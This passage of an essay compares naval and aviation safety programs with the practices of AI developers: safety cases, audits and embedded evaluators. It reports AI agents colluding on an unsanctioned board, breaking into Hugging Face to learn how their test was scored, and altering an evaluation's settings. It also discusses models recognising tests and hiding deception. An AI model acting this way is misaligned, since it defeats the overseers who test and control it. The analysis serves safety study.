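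In practice, outsiders often can't get the evidence. In *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights, the speaker had to estimate which security level the leading AI companies had reached because none of them states it publicly. An inspector with inside access would still depend partly on what the company chose to show. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the authors judge that neither of the top two is feasible yet. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change, so each one should expire when its assumptions no longer hold. A submarine's certificate can also lapse, but submarines change more slowly than AI systems.

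### Trusting Yudkowsky or Soares

Alignment mindset is the hardest dimension to check, because Yudkowsky wrote that a project wanting it would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares. If only these two people can certify a project, nobody else can discover that they are wrong, and nobody can apply the standard once they are gone. Both also belong to the institute that wrote the standard. Their own results make the problem worse, since Bensinger reported in 2022 that both felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on.

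The best reply is that Yudkowsky was describing a shortage of qualified people in 2017 and never made their approval part of the definition. He qualified the remark with a reference to the researcher Paul Christiano. He also advised anyone who insisted on what he called "the impossible way" to start with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a brilliant machine learning researcher. New fields often begin with very few competent judges. Rickover chose his officers himself, and few people in 1950 could have checked his choices. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be good at recognizing a bad solution, as people who have failed at it many times often are.

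This reply justifies listening to the two men, but not relying on them alone. Computer security suggests a way around the difficulty. Finding a hidden flaw may take rare talent, but any competent engineer can confirm the flaw once it has been found. People who claim this talent can earn trust by finding flaws that everyone else missed, and outsiders can track how often they do.

The method works only when someone can demonstrate the flaw, which nobody can yet do for a system that hasn't been built. The reader lc made a similar point about the National Security Agency, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of an organization with substantial resources. lc argued that its staff do well at tasks such as breaking into a particular router because even a manager with no technical knowledge can see whether they succeeded. The same manager, in lc's view, could not tell good AI research from bluffing.

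### From judgment to evidence

SUBSAFE takes nearly the opposite approach to Yudkowsky's test for alignment mindset, which depends almost entirely on who does the work. SUBSAFE certifies a submarine on signed evidence, regardless of how skilled the workers were.

SUBSAFE still needs people with judgment. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy formally appoints specialists to set the standards in a defined technical area, decide whether a departure from them is acceptable, and answer for the decision. But each specialist has authority only in that area and must discuss decisions with the program managers and the safety office. The Navy can replace a specialist without rewriting the standards.

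Several writers on AI safety want to replace personal trust with stated practices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for researchers, backed by public audits, criticism from the wider community and staged attacks. It compares its norms to the habits of high-reliability organizations, such as a preoccupation with failure. The VA taught its hospital staff the same habits, but deaths and permanent injuries did not detectably fall. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a part that one can install. Culture affects which precautions people think of and feel entitled to take, but it doesn't ensure that they take them. A checkable criterion should therefore specify an action and the record it leaves.

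Yudkowsky's description of the adequate grade contains a good starting point. He wants the project to write down the assumptions on which its safety depends, as neutral statements of fact, and to monitor whether they are true. A company could build a test on that:

1. Before each major training run, the technical lead signs a list of these assumptions. Each comes with a measurement that would show it to be false.
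2. Specialists who don't report to the lead look for missing assumptions. The company keeps their objections and the lead's answers.
3. The lead also predicts, with probabilities, how the new system will misbehave. An outside body stores the predictions so that nobody can alter them.
4. After the run, outside testers look for serious misbehavior and compare what they find with the predictions.
5. If the lead foresaw fewer than, say, eight of the ten worst problems, the company can't start a larger run until it explains what the lead missed.
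6. Only a technical authority can waive a step, in writing and for a limited time.
7. Auditors pick a few assumptions without warning and trace all the evidence behind them, as SUBSAFE's auditors do with critical components.

A single good result is not conclusive, because a lead who usually foresees only half of serious problems would still foresee eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. A lead could also cheat by predicting everything, so the predictions need probabilities and the scoring must penalize false alarms. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will become box-ticking, and they want auditors to choose their own measures and keep those measures from being gamed. The test's worst weakness is that it measures foresight about systems weak enough to examine safely, and foresight about more powerful ones may be a different skill.

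Test results can also be falsified. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that Elaine Thomas falsified results for about half the castings her foundry produced for the Navy, affecting 30 submarines. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego", committed by someone who thought she knew better than those who set the standards. The Navy could still assess the metal afterward, which took 50,000 hours of engineering work and contributed to a total cost of nearly $14 million. An AI company would have to keep a copy of every system it tested so that auditors could repeat the tests later.

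*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* raises the more basic objection that it is too early to write engineering specifications for AGI, and that people now trying to do so are wasting their time. Its author is a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and instruments to survive in the sun's corona, though he did not work directly on such projects and does not call himself an expert on them. The objection is persuasive for specifications of the machine, since nobody knows what an AGI will look like inside. It is weaker against specifications for the company, because a company can record its assumptions and predictions whatever it is building.

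The first version of a written test would certainly have mistakes. The Navy changed SUBSAFE's original criterion 37 times in 11 years before it put the requirements into a manual in 1974. A written test would make an AI company rely less on any one person's judgment when applying the standard, but people with good judgment would still have to notice what the test missed and rewrite it.

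## Where does the comparison with AI developers break down?

The precedent argument assumes that AI developers could change how they work, as the Navy and the airlines did, and that the changes would have a similar effect. Critics point to five differences between AI systems and reactors, submarines and airliners. Some would only make reliability harder to achieve, while others would mean that a company could copy Rickover's office in every detail and still not get his results.

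### No second try

The Navy created SUBSAFE after a disaster, and a White House commission set its safety goal for the airlines after a series of disasters. An AI developer might not be able to learn from a disaster, because if a system killed everyone or permanently took control, nobody could use an investigation's findings to build a better system.

Space probes give some idea of how hard it is to succeed without a second try. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Engineers could not reproduce its 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. The best guess is that during those months, fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines, then exploded when the engine restarted.

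Naval Reactors is a partial counterexample because it never had a reactor accident of its own, and its staff learned from blown fuses and other people's disasters instead. But the program could have survived an accident, because Rickover could have built another prototype if the one in Idaho had melted down.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, replies that AI developers can also learn from failures that don't end the world. They might, for example, catch a system trying to seize power. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time by practicing in similar situations where less is at stake, as with the Moon landing. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about nine miles of the surface. But NASA also learned from a disaster, redesigning the capsule after three astronauts died in a launch pad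 fire in 1967.

Rehearsals help only if they resemble the real thing. Steven Byrnes, the physicist who thinks it is too early to write engineering specifications for AGI, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026) that no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AGIs invent new technologies and have a real chance to entrench their power. People once worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Byrnes compares gradual testing to setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, which would not show whether the full-sized bomb was safe.

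The comparison is a little too strong, because small tests can help if they measure something that changes steadily as the danger approaches. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in layers and counted neutrons as it grew. Fermi used the counts to predict, before the layer was added, which one would make the chain reaction sustain itself. AI developers have no measurement that predicts danger as well as the neutron count did.

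### A specification for an agent

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam said on Twitter that people worried about human extinction had made "one of the dumbest mistakes" imaginable by rejecting safety practices from other fields. The next year he complained that almost nobody in AI alignment was saying they had to "actually write a damn specification". He meant hundreds of pages of required behaviors and acceptable error rates for different uses.

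Byrnes describes what his former colleagues did when they built equipment that had to work:

1. They stated exactly what the device must do in every situation they cared about, and what heat, vibration or sabotage it must withstand.
2. They built models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and allowed for parts that failed.
3. They compared the predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produced many measurements rather than a simple pass or fail, so the engineers could discover what their models had left out.
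4. They tested it at full scale in realistic conditions if they could.
5. They built it with constant checks, in an organization that investigated near misses and held its suppliers to the same standard.

These methods can work when there is only one try. His colleagues built instruments for the sun's corona that worked there, although nobody could test them in those conditions beforehand.

He thinks an AGI would fail at the first step. Suppose an investor wants one to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could make decisions that its owner couldn't specify.

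Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum, without which the task would be hopeless. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an AGI's motives rather than its actions, but he doesn't know how to write one. He also agrees with Achiam that AI development lacks engineering discipline, and he blames OpenAI and its competitors for that.

Several readers thought he had asked for too much. The most persuasive objection is that engineers only need to specify what a system must not do. One reader suggested starting with the law. Another suggested Leveson's methods, in which engineers list the outcomes they can't accept and the conditions that could lead to them. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they must keep it indoors during thunderstorms. SUBSAFE, with its two narrow goals, works in much the same way.

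Byrnes has considered requiring an AGI to obey the law. He argues that an AGI that obeyed only the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes, however long the list was, while for one that obeyed the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. Nobody knows how to build either kind reliably. SUBSAFE's engineers could test whether a pipe joint would keep the sea out, but nobody can yet measure whether a trained model will obey the law.

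Other readers proposed ways around the problem:

- One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for chatbots, covering requests about weapons, medicine and much else, and that these grow as the models improve. The reader still broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI.
- Another suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of hack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car could be that reliable on a warm indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain.
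- A third hoped for safety in numbers. If 99.9% of an AGI's copies were well behaved, they could police the rest.
- Anton Troynikov proposed specifying the physical things an AGI depends on. Engineers can limit its computing power and electricity, and build a switch that cuts off its data center.

Adding copies of a system improves safety only if the copies fail independently. If three independent copies each miss a danger one time in a thousand, all three will miss it one time in a billion. If they miss it because of a shared flaw, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, which is a million times as often. Ariane 5's main and backup computers failed together because they shared a flaw.

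Troynikov's switch is the closest of these proposals to what the Navy does, because engineers can specify exactly what the switch must do and test whether it does that. But someone must decide in time to use it, and it is useless if the AGI is already running somewhere else.

### Margins without a theory

Naval engineers could calculate how far a reactor was from danger because they understood the physics. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on this kind of knowledge. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aerospace or nuclear power, the people writing one can usually assume that the same input will produce the same output and that engineers understand the system's parts. Developers of large language models,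 by contrast, train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterward what the models can do.

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer argues that refinery engineers can estimate the risk of an explosion from years of failure records and detailed models of what causes what, but AI companies have neither for a catastrophe caused by AI. The Manhattan Project physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere were in a better position than AI companies because they could calculate the risk. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million.

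In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded, for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similar. The lower figure is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The survey only collected opinions about a whole field, and the engineer warns readers not to take the comparison at face value. Researchers have to rely on opinions because they can't calculate the risk.

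Anesthesia is the best counterexample to the idea that reliability requires a good theory. Scientists still do not fully understand how anesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet deaths from anesthesia fell about tenfold. Anesthesiologists could keep learning because each failure killed a single patient. To become reliable, a profession needs either a good theory or the chance to learn from its mistakes. An AGI developer with only one try and little understanding of its system would have neither, so these two problems are much worse together than either would be alone.

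People can also mistake partial understanding for a margin of safety. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI website, recounts Richard Feynman's criticism of NASA after the Challenger accident. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights, and NASA treated the thickness that remained as a safety factor. Feynman objected that the designers had expected no erosion, so the erosion was evidence that they didn't understand the seals. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

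One remedy is to test the people who make the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who approves an AI system sign a statement that they understand it well enough, and list what they don't understand. Examiners would then ask them to explain the safety case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it when the facts change. Barrett and colleagues tried out the paperwork on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its machines. They designed the tests but did not give them to anyone, so nobody knows whether an executive who was bluffing would fail. The method could reveal that a company doesn't understand its system, but the company would need some other way to gain that understanding.

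### Systems that respond to testing

Unlike a pipe being inspected for cracks, an AI system might recognize that someone is testing it and behave well until the test is over. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls this a problem that high-reliability engineering "largely does not face".

The Navy's 7,600 reactor-years are good evidence partly because a reactor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, whereas an AI system might behave differently when tested. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and has a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems. If the system passes once, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to 9%. If it passes three such independent tests, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if half of all unsafe systems can recognize the tests and behave well during them, one pass reduces the chance only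 to 35%, and further passes can never reduce it below 33%.

Training a model to correct a failure can make the failure harder to detect. MIRI's engineer distinguishes evident failures, which people notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver notices a flat tire right away but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. If developers find that a model deceives them in a test and then train it to pass that test, the training may make the model honest, or it may replace an evident failure with a hidden one by teaching the model to deceive them in ways the test can't catch.

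Engineers have some experience with cheating, but usually by people. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers in West Virginia helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not switch on the full controls. An AI developer can also run tests that look like normal use, but a more capable model may be better at distinguishing them from the real thing.

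Security experts routinely plan for opponents who adapt, and the Navy has to as well, because its engineers may sell secrets and its suppliers may fake test results. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and have struggled in practice to use the methods of one in the other. An AI developer would have to combine the two, because the system whose safety it is checking might also be the opponent.

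Controls on people also rely on the checker understanding the work about as well as the person being checked. A colleague caught Elaine Thomas's false steel tests because he could read the records as well as she could. An inspector would be less likely to catch false records from an AI system that understood them better than the inspector did.

### Months instead of decades

SUBSAFE's auditors visit each shipyard every two years, and the submarines they certify stay in service for decades. An AI company may replace its best model several times between two visits. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build products on models that someone else owns and can update without notice. Those companies can't control changes the way SUBSAFE does with its re-entry procedure.

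Barrett and colleagues worry that pressure to release systems quickly weakens scrutiny just as AI tools make it easy to produce a convincing safety case that no human has really understood. They expect that moving from everyday reliability to the level of aviation would require vastly more evidence. One of Byrnes's readers, who had worked on large cloud services, said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further step takes far more money than the last and sacrifices far more features and speed. The reader expected any company that accepted these sacrifices to lose to one that didn't.

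The Navy programs were better protected from budget and commercial pressure than AI developers are. The Columbia board found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure, and neither program had to win customers. But Rickover was still racing the Soviet Union and had a fixed deadline, and the Navy later skipped the submarine Scorpion's full overhaul to save time.

Pace is also the only one of the five differences that people could remove by agreement. Trained models will be hard to understand under any law, but governments can limit how quickly companies release them. Airlines compete on price, but they still can't fly uncertified aircraft. Governments would have to apply such rules to all the leading companies, and eventually to other countries, which is a harder political problem than any the Navy faced.

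### The case that AI is not so novel

Joshua Kroll and his co-authors think that AI researchers exaggerate these differences. They argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that disasters in many industries share the same organizational causes:

- People underestimate risks or hide them.
- Managers reward growth and speed more than safety.
- Everyone is always in a rush.
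- Nobody wants to hear bad news.
- Engineers assume that safe parts make a safe system.
- Designers leave the hardest decisions to operators, who then take the blame.

Silicon Valley Bank is an example of the bad-news problem. Its risk staff ran a test, found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen and the bank collapsed. Something similar could happen at an AI company whose tests gave an unwelcome result, whether or not anyone understood the AI model being tested.

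Their best evidence is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps services such as Google's running. These systems change constantly, belong to competing companies and sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, but they almost always work. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.99% uptime, for instance, allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. When a team uses up its budget, it delays new launches. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but the engineers discourage this by requiring a written review afterward.

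Site reliability engineering is good evidence that fast-changing commercial software can be reliable, but it doesn't solve the problem of having only one try. Its engineers deliberately accept some failure, within an "error budget", and learn from it. For a disaster that nobody could recover from, that budget would have to be zero. Kroll and colleagues don't address this problem because they reject treating hypothetical future AI as an existential risk. They want researchers to concentrate on the harm AI systems are doing now.

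Their list also has the reverse of the weakness that Roberts admits in her own field. They start with disasters and look for bad habits, so they can't show how often organizations with the same habits avoid disaster. They even count Scorpion as covered by SUBSAFE, although the Navy never certified the submarine. The rush was real, but the case shows what can happen when a navy skips its safety program, not when the program fails.

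Feakins and colleagues defend the older methods more narrowly. They think safety cases can work for advanced AI, but that AI researchers have adopted the name without following the practice. In many of the proposals they reviewed, a developer would finish a model, test it for dangerous behavior and argue from the results that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because its designers made careful decisions from the beginning, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer could start its safety case before training, for example by deciding what to leave out of the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons. The argument would then depend less on tests that a model might recognize, though someone would still have to check that the early decisions had worked.

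### Forty-three studies of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the technology's early years, international strategy, treaties and international agencies, and domestic safety rules. These researchers compare the two technologies because both have peaceful and military uses and could do enormous harm. They also repeatedly list the same differences: AI is software and hard to monitor, it is advancing unusually fast, private companies lead its development, and governments have not agreed on its dangers the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

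Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides terms for thinking about deterrence and arms races, and warnings such as the failure of the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. It also makes ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely. The modest part of the precedent argument, that a standard nobody has met may still be achievable, doesn't require a close resemblance either.

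Only the studies of domestic safety rules address the harder question of whether methods from reactors and aircraft would make AI safer. Hatz describes these studies as fairly new and quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. But she included only works that made recommendations for AI and examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Authors who thought the comparison was useless had less reason to write such a study, so their views may be underrepresented.

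### Which differences matter most

A difference between AI developers and these organizations weakens the precedents if it removes something that made the Navy's or the airlines' methods work. If the methods would still work but a company would have to apply them more strictly, the difference only raises the standard the company must meet.

| Difference | Effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No second try | Mainly raises the standard | Developers must find their mistakes in rehearsals and small failures, as Naval Reactors did; SUBSAFE and aviation become weaker precedents |
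| No specification | Weakens the precedents | A technical authority needs requirements that it can check |
| Little understanding | Weakens the precedents | Nobody can calculate a margin, or tell how far a test result will hold in new conditions |
| Response to testing | Weakens the precedents | A clean record may show only that the system recognized the tests |
| Speed and rivalry | Raises the standard | Companies or governments could slow down |

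The three differences that weaken the precedents all concern the machine itself, so a company could not remove them by reorganizing. It could set up an independent technical authority, but that authority would have few measurable requirements to enforce. Better science would help with all three differences. If researchers could reliably tell from a model's internal workings what it was aiming at, engineers could write a requirement about its aims, measure how close the model came to violating it, and check compliance without relying on the model's behavior during a test.

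## How close are AI developers to these practices now?

Five practices recur among the Navy programs, the airlines and the nuclear power companies. Someone outside product management owns the safety requirements, waivers are rare and recorded, outsiders inspect the work, staff report and investigate near misses, and somebody has the authority to stop work. An AI company can let inspectors in and record its waivers without waiting for better science. The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI measure up to the five practices as of early December 2026.

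| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner of requirements | Partial: a named officer, who is also a senior executive | Partial: advisers recommend, executives decide |
| Rare, recorded waivers | Weak: leaders can rewrite the rule | Weak: leaders can rewrite the rule |
| Outside inspection | Broad access, by invitation | Narrower access, by invitation |
| Near misses | Some disclosure | Outside investigation of its worst known incident |
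| Authority to stop | Leaders and board | Leaders and a board committee |

### Who owns the requirements

Both companies have written safety policies and people in charge of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards it wants as its models become more dangerous. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Like the director of Naval Reactors, he understands the technology and is responsible for both safety and results. But Anthropic can replace Kaplan at any time, whereas the law gives the Navy's director an eight-year term.

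Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a new model and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can then halt a release. The committee has a veto like a technical authority's, but executives still choose the standards that a model must meet.

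Neither company has many measurable requirements that someone could be responsible for meeting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make standardized claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, so she worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

### Inspectors inside the building

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside body but works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's, and reports on the company's safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" too.

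Anthropic announced its first team on October 15, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories it specified in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

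Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who have seen the evidence can publish their conclusions instead. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR, one of these evaluators, is freer to publish than bank examiners, who keep their findings confidential, but it has far less power. Examiners have a legal right of access and regulators can punish a bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

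OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside bodies on November 16:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It chooses its own priorities within that run.
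- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest public terms. The information on the two at OpenAI comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

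| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Right to publish | Yes | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Company's control | Redacts within preset categories | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Approves the staff, can request redactions and decides on further access |

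Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. These provisions make it harder for OpenAI to hide a refusal, though they don't force it to be open.

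Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The main complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) is that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She wanted more conversations with employees because they "help you find your blind spots."

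OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but thinks it has fallen short of Altman's pledge.

In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often grant software companies such a delay so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding about poor management, which attackers can't exploit.

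### What the inspectors have found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, was the first major report from inside Anthropic. It estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for just over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

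METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion, which a company might prefer to keep quiet because it could alarm regulators.

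Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. SUBSAFE's evidence is also secret, but its auditors can withhold a certificate.

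The inspection was small by the nuclear industry's standards. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, while an INPO team spends about 80 person-weeks on a single nuclear site. Apollo's six people at OpenAI could spend about 100 if they work full time, so OpenAI's critics have a better case against the program's scope than against its size.

An earlier review shows how far the companies are from SUBSAFE's standard of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report concluding that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to prove much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".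 METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence gathered after the model's release supported that conclusion.

Under SUBSAFE, a sound weld without adequate records fails certification. METR finished its review months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was expected to correct the report, but the review did not affect the model. It is useful criticism, but it came too late to prevent the release.

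In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few people and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. INPO's inspectors were also close to the people they inspected, but a federal regulator backed them, and METR has no equivalent.

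Brundage and colleagues write that the best AI auditing had reached only AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, by January 2026. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole.

METR's work at Anthropic appears to be somewhere between these two levels. METR's staff analyzed internal data themselves, but the November report covers one question about research speed and does not assess the company's security or decision-making. OpenAI's pilots allow close study of a few subjects, which puts them nearer to AAL-1. Neither program comes close to the highest level, AAL-4.

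Brundage and colleagues also want an official body to oversee auditors, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI has instead negotiated different terms with different assessors. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so some of the people calling for audits would also carry them out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

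In July 2026, AI agents (models that can take actions with software on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. The break-in was an incident for Hugging Face, but also a near miss, because more capable agents with worse aims might have done far more damage.

OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to investigate. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that five agents had run commands on its own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation.

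By the standards of most industries, this was a good investigation. Outsiders published specific and embarrassing findings within weeks. But OpenAI chose which outsiders could investigate, whereas an airline can't choose its crash investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board has a legal right to the evidence and would investigate even if the airline objected.

A warning was on record before the break-in, as one was before the midair collision at Washington. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. It thought the agents could not yet make such deployments hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months.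 The warning was too general for OpenAI to learn from it which test would go wrong, but it gave the company a reason to check whether its isolated agents were really isolated.

After that summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra. Both also joined a White House accord that commits its signers to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Altman made his promise about outside evaluators after details of the attack became public. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports it.

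In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack. He and his colleagues later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with the investigation. Even so, a company that wants employees to report near misses has to persuade them that reporting is safe, and firing the person who helped the investigators makes that harder.

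The companies also have nothing like ASIAS, the database in which airlines pool information from routine flights. A rival can read METR's account of the July attack, but it can't routinely search OpenAI's smaller failures for problems that its own systems might share. Airlines accept this sharing partly because they do not compete on safety. AI companies may worry that a detailed report would reveal how they train their models, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

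### Rewriting the rule instead of waiving it

AI companies have recorded some departures from their own requirements. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of safety evaluations three days late. But when a requirement becomes a serious obstacle, a company can change it, and then it no longer needs a waiver.

In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it amended the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The people who took secrets from Naval Reactors and the Manhattan Project were insiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is closer to a real waiver procedure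 than Anthropic's amendment, but the executives who want to release the model would also grant the waiver.

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone.

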